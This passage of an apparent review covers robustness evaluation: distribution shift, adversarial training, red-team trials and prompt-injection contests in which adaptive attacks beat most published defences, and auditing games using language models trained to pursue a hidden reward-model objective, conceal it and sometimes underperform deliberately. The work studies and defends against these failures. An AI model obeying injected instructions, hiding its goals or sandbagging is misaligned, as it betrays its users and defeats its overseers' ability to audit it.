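The later network ResNet-50 scored 66% on fog, meaning it made about two thirds as many errors as AlexNet, and averaged 76.7% over all 15 corruptions. On undamaged photographs, though, its error rate was 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, or about 55% as many errors. Several years of progress had therefore helped much less on damaged photographs than on clean ones, and Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement in how much accuracy a network lost when photographs were damaged.

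Corrupting inputs artificially allows controlled experiments, since the tester knows exactly what changed. But Koh and colleagues cite evidence that a model can withstand corrupted images and still fail on a dataset collected differently. They also cite evidence that one method improved robustness on a standard image collection but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

### When accuracy at home predicts accuracy elsewhere

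Developers can't test a model on every kind of input, so it helps to know whether the best model on familiar data is also the best on unfamiliar data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many types and plotted each model's accuracy outside the training distribution against its accuracy inside it. On many datasets the points fell almost exactly on a line after both axes were rescaled with the inverse normal function $\Phi^{-1}$, which also appears in randomized smoothing. For 219 ImageNet models tested on new photographs, collected by closely following the original procedure, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. Changing the model's size, the length of training or the amount of data moved models along the line but seldom off it.

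The models still lost accuracy on the new data, but their ranking held steady. The advice was therefore simply to improve ordinary accuracy, which would also improve accuracy on new data.

Camelyon17 was an exception. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50% to 95%. Miller and colleagues found scatter but no clear downward trend. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at the same data. They produced 1,000 models by retraining the last layer of ten versions of one network with different random starts and for different lengths of time. Within nearly every version, the models that did slightly better at the training hospitals did worse at the new one. The pattern disappeared when the researchers pooled all ten versions and kept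 only the models trained for one fixed length of time, which may be why earlier studies had missed it. They found inverse patterns in four of five further datasets.

A shortcut can cause this. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, a model learns to treat any animal on grass as a cow, which helps on typical photographs but fails on a camel in a pasture. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, together with input details irrelevant to the answer, can also be enough to turn the correlation negative.

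On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on shifted data. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens because most leading datasets never change a shortcut in a way that hurts the model. They work out the conditions under which a shift would expose a shortcut, and suggest looking for natural upheavals, such as a pandemic, that break old associations. The label "misspecified" is fair only for benchmarks meant to test for shortcuts. The others can still help a developer who is worried about, for example, how a model will handle images from a new camera.

 

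Averages can also hide the problem. Suppose a second hospital supplies 100 test scans, and a scanner mark points to the wrong diagnosis on 40 of them. Model A gets 28 of those 40 right and 42 of the other 60, for a total of 70. Model B relies more on the mark and gets 18 of the 40 right and 57 of the other 60, for a total of 75. B looks better at both hospitals, yet it misreads 22 of the 40. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for such groups. They found coherent subsets, some larger than half the outside test set, in which higher accuracy on familiar data predicted lower accuracy on the subset. A search for reversals will tend to find some, so the size of the subsets is more informative than their existence.

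### Choosing a model to deploy

Accuracy on familiar data is a reasonable first filter for models, but a poor way to choose among those that pass. Teney and colleagues point out that when it is negatively correlated with accuracy on unfamiliar data, selecting models by it will necessarily miss the ones that do best on unfamiliar data. Using it to decide when to stop training has the same problem.

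Labelled examples from the place of use are the best remedy, and a few hundred are enough to detect a large failure. With 400 scans and an accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about four percentage points, far smaller than the 23-point gap on Camelyon17. A developer without such scans can reserve one hospital's data for choosing between models and another's for the final test, as Koh and colleagues did with separate groups of cameras. It also helps to report results for groups of patients as well as the average, and to train each candidate several times, because models that differ only in their random initialization can score alike on data from the training hospitals and very differently on data from others.

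### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training is the main defence against small hostile changes. It follows the worst-case formula from Mądry and colleagues, with an inner search for a damaging change and an outer update to the model. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a common version on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as horse and truck:

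1. Start with a training image and add a small random change. No pixel value may move by more than 8 on the 255-step scale.
2. Calculate the input gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a slight change to each pixel.
3. Move every pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, and pull back any that has gone past the limit of 8.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until there have been ten moves.
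5. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered image, balanced against the loss on the original.

The ten moves make each round of training take about nine times as much computation as usual. The best model, which classifies tiny pictures into ten groups, also trained on 300 million synthetic images and needed more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Versions that make a single move need less computation but can fail badly. *SORA* (2026) reports that one of them kept only 1.9% accuracy under attack on a set of medical images, while the paper's own single-move method kept 35.5%.

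The leaderboard RobustBench compares defences using AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are attacks designed with knowledge of the particular defence. These are its CIFAR-10 figures for changes of up to 8 per pixel value:

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Lowest accuracy under a known attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0.0% |
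| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| MeanSparse, an addition to the model below | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The record dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the same model first in June 2026. MeanSparse seemed to beat it with 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack lowered its score to 73.10%. Another defence fell from 18.5% to 7.4%, so even the standard test can overstate robustness. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the RobustBench record is 42.66%.

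A perfect score isn't a sensible target. In a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people agreed with the original labels of attacked images only about 90% of the time, because some of the changes had made the picture look like something else.

The loss in ordinary accuracy also looks small in the table, at about one point, because the record holder is a larger network than the undefended one and had the extra training images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with undefended models of the same or similar design. The average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four benchmarks, or from 4 to 14 points for exact matches alone. The best undefended CIFAR-10 model scores 99.5%, so the record holder makes more than twelve times as many mistakes as that model on ordinary photographs.

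That trade-off is hard to justify for a hospital whose scans attackers cannot alter, and easier to justify for a filter that people try to evade every day. Robustness to attacks and robustness to ordinary disturbances overlap a little. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one adversarial defence, which attackers had already beaten, still made a model noticeably more robust to ordinary disturbances.

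### Why robust models are easier to read

The input gradient in the second step above is also a simple form of feature attribution. The gradient of an ordinary image classifier looks like static when drawn as a picture. Tsipras and colleagues reported in 2019 that the gradients of adversarially trained models tend to follow edges and shapes that a person would recognise.

Ilyas and colleagues offered an explanation the same year. They altered images so that a model misclassified them, relabelled each image with the model's wrong answer, and trained a new model on the result. The new labels looked wrong to people, yet the new model classified unaltered images correctly far more often than chance. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that people don't notice but that do predict the category. According to this explanation, adversarial training stops a model from relying on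 such fragile patterns, which makes it easier to interpret but less accurate.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute the weakness instead to how the network stores information internally. A network can represent more properties, or features, than it has internal units by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. This works because few features are normally present at once, but an attacker can raise many of them slightly at the same time. If 50 features each overlap a target by 0.1, raising each one by 0.04 adds 0.004 per feature to the target, or 0.2 in total.

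Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and vulnerability to attack in toy networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 units. Networks whose features overlapped more were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. The researchers then tested versions of ResNet18, a real image classifier, trained against attacks of different strengths. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which suggests less overlap. But nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a real network, so the experiment doesn't show that superposition makes these networks vulnerable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also connects the two, using toy models and public datasets.

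The two accounts are partly compatible. Gorton and Lewis think the 2019 relabelling result fits theirs, because the overlapping features are useful ones. The accounts differ over whether a model gives up useful evidence or storage space to become robust. Neither implies that a readable model uses the right evidence, since training against faint changes would not stop a model from relying on the scanner mark.

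### Driving, handling objects and using tools

Results on tasks closer to physical systems are mixed. Koh and colleagues tested object recognition in driving images from different locations and found no appreciable drop in performance, so they left that dataset out of WILDS. Miller and colleagues tested 39 models that estimate an object's position and orientation, which robots need to do to grasp things. Accuracy under changed lighting and textures closely followed accuracy under the original conditions, but all the images were computer renderings. Neither experiment put a model in control of a machine, where one mistake changes the camera images the model receives next.

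Software agents, which carry out tasks by calling other programs, face this problem too. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested an agent with a second component that checked its tool calls for invented details. On unfamiliar tools, the agent completed only about 2% of tasks, with or without safety measures. The checker still caught the errors it was built for, but only 27% of failed attempts contained such errors. Most failures involved other problems, such as badly formed calls or refusing to make a necessary call.

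The 2% figure is weak evidence about the effect of unfamiliarity alone, because the new tasks were also much harder, averaging 12.4 turns and taking up to 32. Following the approach of the wheat experiment, researchers could separate the two effects by training a second agent partly on the new tools and giving it the same tasks.

Benchmark shifts are therefore better for showing that a model can fail than for predicting how much accuracy it will lose at a particular site. Camelyon17 includes data from only five hospitals, and a sixth might resemble the training hospitals or differ from all of them.

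## Attack trials on systems in use

Language models and the agents built on them face two main kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for a chemical weapon. A prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent follows them against its user's wishes. Researchers studying attacks on image models could limit an attacker to small pixel changes, but nothing comparable limits what someone can write in an email. Most evidence about these attacks therefore comes from red teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses.

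### Why a fixed list of attacks is a weak test

The easiest way to test a defence is to collect attacks that worked on earlier models and count how many still work, but this doesn't show how well the defence withstands attackers who adapt to it. Suppose a developer gathers 1,000 known jailbreaks, trains a filter on 800 of them, and finds that it blocks 198 of the other 200. The attack success rate is 1%, and the developer followed the usual rule of keeping training and test examples apart. But all 1,000 attacks came from people who had never encountered this filter. A real attacker who is blocked will try something else and keep whatever gets through.

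In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that most researchers who propose defences for language models test them on such lists, or with generic attack programs that run on little computing power. They consider this worse than how adversarial machine learning researchers tested defences a decade earlier. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* also warns that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is.

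To measure the difference, Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 recent defences again. They used four kinds of attacker: a program guided by the model's gradients, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to produce better attacks, a program that repeatedly varies its most promising attempts, and more than 500 people in an online competition. For each defence, they picked the attacker they thought most likely to succeed.

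Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which add instructions for the model, let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. Training on examples of attacks did no better. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, rose from 2% to 96%. Four of the defences were separate detectors that screen text for attacks. The search program got past three more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

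Keeping a defence secret helped only a little. MELON depends on a check that attackers supposedly don't know about. The search program beat it 76% of the time when given no information about the defence, and 95% when given full details.

The human attackers did best. Nasr and colleagues compared them with the search program on a subset of scenarios, and the people succeeded in all of them while the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because a scenario counted as broken if any of the hundreds of participants broke it.

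These experiments show that attackers can beat the defences, but not what resources they need to do so. Nasr and colleagues allowed plenty of computing power and gave the search program each detector's confidence score, which a commercial product could withhold. They also accept that detectors can stop unsophisticated attackers. They think training gives meaningful protection only when developers generate new attacks during training, as in adversarial training for images. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly trained its Gemini models on automatically generated prompt injections, and reported a lower attack success rate with no significant loss on normal tasks.

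### Thousands of hours against one defence

Anthropic's trial of its first Constitutional Classifiers came closer to measuring the attackers' effort. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes two filters placed around a language model. The input classifier checks what the user sends and can block it before the model answers. The output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it and can stop it partway. To train both, the developers wrote a "constitution" of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content and had language models produce examples of each.

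Participants in the trial tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets a model to answer most of a set of forbidden questions in detail. This is a sensible test of weapons risks because someone building a weapon needs help with many steps. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of red teaming, nobody found a universal jailbreak that extracted about as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

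The result applies to an early version, which refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that increased refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. They tested this version with automated attacks, so the 3,000 hours of testing apply only to the early one.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a later version in a week-long challenge with eight levels. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four people cleared every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The earlier trial had found no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours. The two results are too close to show that the later version was weaker, but they do show that a long trial without a universal jailbreak can't rule one out. The classifiers still made attacks take a lot of effort, which may be enough to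 deter people with less skill or patience. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) have since added probes to the design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

Refusals caused by safeguards remain a concern. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model for general use, has classifiers that block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), these classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1's did, and Anthropic says they are just as robust. When the classifiers block a request, an older Claude model answers instead, so the user gets a weaker answer rather than none.

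Trials also need a strict definition of success. SecurityWeek reported that after a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, an earlier model, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from elsewhere and the rest contained only general information already in public sources. A trial that counts any answer on a forbidden topic as a success will give a higher success rate than one that requires dangerous detail.

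### Competitions against AI agents

Companies also pay the public to attack agents. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a month-long contest with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 agents in 44 simulated deployments, such as a medical assistant with access to patient records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 made an agent violate a policy. Participants repeatedly got every model to commit every type of violation the contest targeted.

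About 3.4 of every 100 attempts succeeded. The paper's main figure is higher, at 12.7%, because it is the success rate per user session, and one session can contain many attempts. The rate was 27.1% for attacks hidden in outside material and 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. Larger or more capable models were not consistently safer.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the strongest attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. One attempt caused a violation in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and for most models ten attempts were enough in nearly all scenarios. These rates are much higher than the contest's because the organisers had already discarded the failed attacks. An attacker with access to someone else's successful attacks has the same advantage.

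A successor contest covered only prompt injection and was harder for attackers, because the agent had to carry out the harmful action and give the user a final reply that showed no sign of it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 of these succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

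Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest, so the attackers were not running out of ideas. But the rules favored them, since they could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, whereas a real attacker would usually have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen in practice.

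These contests have become routine. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that a new series aimed at agents had $300,000 in prizes. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 24 models were attacked in the round held from 16 to 27 November 2026, and the share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

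### What a 1% success rate means

A success rate per attempt sounds reassuring when it is low, but attackers can try again. If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P(k) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 1%, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The first success takes 100 attempts on average, and half of attackers would succeed by the 69th.

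Real attempts are not independent. Suppose instead that an agent has ten equally common tasks, and that attacks succeed 10% of the time on one of them and never on the other nine. The average success rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on each task the attacker has almost certainly broken the one vulnerable task and none of the others, so the overall rate is about 10%, not 63%. The average effort to first success is no longer meaningful, because attacks on nine of the tasks never succeed.

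Published results for Claude Opus 4.5 fall between these extremes. The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong prompt injections. The second row is the formula applied to the rate for one attempt.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measured success rate | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% |
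| Rate if attempts were independent | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts and badly for 100. Some targets were probably much harder to break than others, and later attempts may have resembled earlier failures. Developers should therefore directly measure success after many attempts instead of calculating it from the success rate for one attempt.

The most useful measure depends on the attack. Someone who plants a malicious web page may get only one try at each agent that visits, so the success rate per attempt matters most. Even then, an injection that works on one copy of a model may well work on thousands. For someone who can query a model all day, the success rate after many attempts matters more. The number of hours or attempts needed for a first success is the best guide to whom a defence will deter, but a poor guide to the effort later attacks will take,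 because once someone shares a universal jailbreak, others can use it with hardly any effort.

### Prompt-injection rates in late 2026

Developers now publish prompt-injection results, but their testing methods differ. The July results come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document published with the model, as quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The Google results come from Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026), and the GPT-6 Sol result comes from Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). Gray Swan's own results come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and, for Kimi, from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

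| Model | Who reported it | What the figure counts | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | One attempt | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic, July 2026 | Within 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, October 2026 | OpenAI's own test of hidden instructions | 2.87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, October 2026 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 0.7% |
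| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google, October 2026 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan | Within 15 attempts | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan | Within 15 attempts | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan | Prompt-injection test | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan | Within 15 attempts | 94.3% |

The ten rows can't be ranked together because they come from different tests. Google reported that Carbon resisted every attack, while Gray Swan found successful attacks on it within 15 attempts, so the two tests must have differed in some way. Results for GPT-5.6 Sol also vary by test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives its average failure rate as 3.77% in OpenAI's tests of hidden instructions, which used an automated attacker that OpenAI had trained, while Anthropic's figure for the same model was 20.0% within 15 attempts.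 Differences within one test are more informative, and the gap between about 2% and 94% in Gray Swan's test is too large to be an artifact of the method. Anthropic's models came close behind Google's in that test.

Gray Swan's tracker puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, at 1.4% for requests for help with chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. Resistance doesn't always improve from one version to the next. OpenAI changed which high-risk requests the GPT-6.2 models refuse after it saw them resist jailbreaks less well, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

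Whether an attack succeeds can depend more on the setting than on the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without added safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company that plans to let an agent use a web browser therefore learns little about the risk from attack tests in a coding environment.

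In one encouraging trial on a real product, the developer Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an assistant that also ran on Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret. According to Willison (2026), none of the 6,000 attempts worked. If those attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the true success rate would very probably be below 0.05%. But they came from volunteers pursuing one narrow goal against one assistant, and skilled attackers with a reason to persist might do better.

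Even the best current benchmark scores share some of the weakness of a fixed list of attacks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but it takes the attacks from its earlier competitions, and after the 13-model contest it gave developers the attacks recorded against their own models. New models may have trained on attacks similar to the test items. In the live contests, where people could adapt, attackers succeeded against even the most resistant model. The lowest success rate per attempt was 0.5% in the 13-model contest and 0.3% in the November 2026 contest, but the scenarios and rules changed, so the two rates don't establish a trend.

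## Experiments on whether interpretability tools find real faults

Interpretability tools are harder to score than attacks on a model. An attack either works or fails, so a red team can count its successes. A heat map may indicate that a classifier relied on the corner of an X-ray, but there is usually no independent record of what the classifier used, and a plausible explanation can be wrong.

Researchers can test an interpretability tool by planting a fault. They train a model to have a known flaw, check that the flaw is there, and give the model to two groups of investigators who don't know what it is. Both groups get the same amount of time, but only one gets the tool. The difference between their success rates, called uplift, measures how much the tool helps. Suppose the model is a pneumonia classifier that relies on a scanner mark in the images. If 12 of 20 people identify the problem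 with heat maps, and 11 of another 20 identify it just by looking through the scans the model got wrong, the uplift is only 5 percentage points.

A complete test also needs some sound models. Otherwise, an investigator who blames the scanner mark every time would get a perfect score.

### Heat maps of scrambled networks

An early experiment of this kind tested whether heat maps, also called saliency maps, depend on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the parameters of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working backwards. A network with random parameters can't recognise anything, so a map that explains the trained network's decisions should change completely. They also trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of networks trained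 on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, then a popular method, failed because it produced nearly the same map after the weights in the upper layers were replaced with random values. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without learning anything. They had looked convincing because people expect a network that recognises birds to rely on the bird's outline.

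A map can pass these checks by depending on the model and still fail to reveal a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this failure in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They added artificial cues to training images, confirmed that the resulting models relied on them, and tried three kinds of explanation: feature attribution, scores for the influence of a concept that the user names, and rankings of the training examples that most affected a prediction. None was effective when the user didn't already know which cue to look for. The methods did especially badly on cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background, which a heat map can highlight without showing that the blur matters.

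Feature attribution also sometimes highlighted the cue in models that did not use it. A hospital that relied on attribution maps could therefore reject a sound model as well as approve a faulty one.

### A model with a hidden objective

A language model can have a fault that is harder to locate, such as an aim that explains dozens of odd habits. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic planted such an aim in a model for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The aim was to get high scores from the reward model, a program that rates a language model's answers during training.

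Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that was trained further in two stages. The first stage used invented documents about a fictional Oxford research paper listing 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as preferring recipes that include chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An investigator who notices the chocolate has found only a symptom, and to win must discover that the model adds it because it believes reward models like it.

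Researchers call this kind of contest an auditing game. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the hidden objective. The fourth could only prompt the model, while the others could also examine its parameters and training data. The result is hard to credit to interpretability because searching the training data for suspicious documents was also a good strategy.

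People can play such a game only once, because they then know the answer, so Bricken and colleagues (2025) used AI agents, which can start afresh each time. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the faulty model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the successful autoencoder may have been a complicated way to search for incriminating text, when an auditor who has the text could search it directly.

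### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

One faulty model is a small sample, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 by further training Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Each behaviour appears in four models, two trained on example conversations and two on documents that describe the behaviour. The researchers then trained every model not to confess. The milder version of this training used only discreet answers to probing questions, while the tougher version also penalised the original confessions.

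The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| What the agent had besides chat | Looks inside the model? | Success rate |
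| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Batches of messages that the model wrote in the user's role | No | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers with an opening chosen in advance | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri, an auditing program | No | 30.9% |
| Replies from the model after a push towards honesty in its activations | Yes | 22.3% |

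In the three most successful set-ups, a helper model wrote many varied prompts and the agent read the results. The five tools for examining the model's internals did worse. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the tougher training, they lowered it by about 3.5 points.

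A tool can lower the success rate by wasting the agent's time. Models pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. In other runs, the agent missed the meaning of a good clue. For a model that fakes programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder turned up items about the format of competition problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

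The sparse autoencoder did help with one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation. On the easiest version of that model, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, but in 15 of 16 when it could read batches of the model's own text.

Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable agent might make better use of the internal tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 game in which investigators who could only prompt the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed. Because all 56 models had a planted behaviour, the success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

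Some of the planted faults may also have been weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, using the smaller Qwen3-14B as the unaltered control. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the control, as the screening required. The paper's auditing method worked on all seven, but an auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may have had little to find. Sheshadri and colleagues had used a lower standard for their Llama models, checking that each showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

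### Turning activations into text and back

Sparse autoencoders leave the investigator with a list of active dictionary items to interpret. A natural language autoencoder produces sentences instead. It uses three models that begin as copies of the same language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train it as follows:

1. The target model reads a passage. Its parameters are frozen, so they never change. The researchers record its activation at one token and one layer, which is a long list of numbers.
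2. The verbalizer receives a prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted where a word would normally go. It writes a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and outputs a list of numbers of the same length.
4. The training program compares the two lists. It adjusts the reconstructor to shrink the difference, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small difference.

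If $h$ is the original activation, $z$ the description and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, training tries to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - R(z)\|^2\right]$$

The researchers convert this into a score:

$$\text{Score} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \bar{h}\|^2\right]}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives a score of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average produced a squared error of 10 and the reconstructions produced an error of 3, the score would be 0.7. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

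Neither formula requires the description to be true, or even readable. The verbalizer and reconstructor could in principle develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became gibberish while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now begin by training both models on short texts by Claude Opus 4.5, which was shown unfinished passages and asked to imagine what a language model would be processing at the point where each one stopped. This gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4 before the main training starts. They also checked the finished system for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the plain meaning.

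The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Some of the new lines were clumsy, but the experiment is better evidence for the descriptions than their plausibility alone.

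### What the descriptions added to an audit

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the method on the model with the hidden objective. For the auditor, they chose an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because that model had no information about the original game. They trained the autoencoder on general text that did not include the invented Oxford documents.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of runs when it had the new tool but no access to the faulty model's training data. Without the tool, it succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the tool's descriptions for that reply, and found that they linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

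An auditor that fails at least 85% of the time can still be useful, because a developer can run it again. With a 12% success rate, the chance of at least one success in ten independent runs is $1 - 0.88^{10}$, or about 72%. With a 3% success rate, it is 26%. But eight or nine of the ten reports would probably be wrong, and the developer would have no answer key to identify the right one.

Agents with the autoencoder were better at connecting the model's quirks to a common cause, but did not find significantly more individual quirks. When agents could search only the collection of training data that contained the invented documents, searching worked well alone and the autoencoder added nothing. The autoencoder would therefore be most useful when the data that would expose a fault are missing or too rare to find, or never existed.

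Some choices in the set-up may have made the task easier. The researchers placed the autoencoder just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had found signs of the hidden objective. The output of autoencoders placed two thirds of the way through mentioned particular quirks but not reward models, and an auditor of a new model wouldn't know in advance where to look. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because the old rules had undervalued it. They set the new rules using 22 reports they had graded by hand, then applied them to every run. The change was reasonable, and it also applied to sparse autoencoders, which still didn't reliably help.

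The most serious limitation is that the descriptions contain false statements, such as naming a king whom the passage never mentions. These appeared at a substantial rate, which further training did not reduce. Readers can catch such a mistake by checking the passage, but they have no text to check when a description concerns the model's reasoning. For this reason, *how robust are natural language autoencoders* avoids calling even an implausible description false. A description of a baking recipe that mentions dogs is probably wrong, but nobody can rule out that the model's computation involved dogs. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

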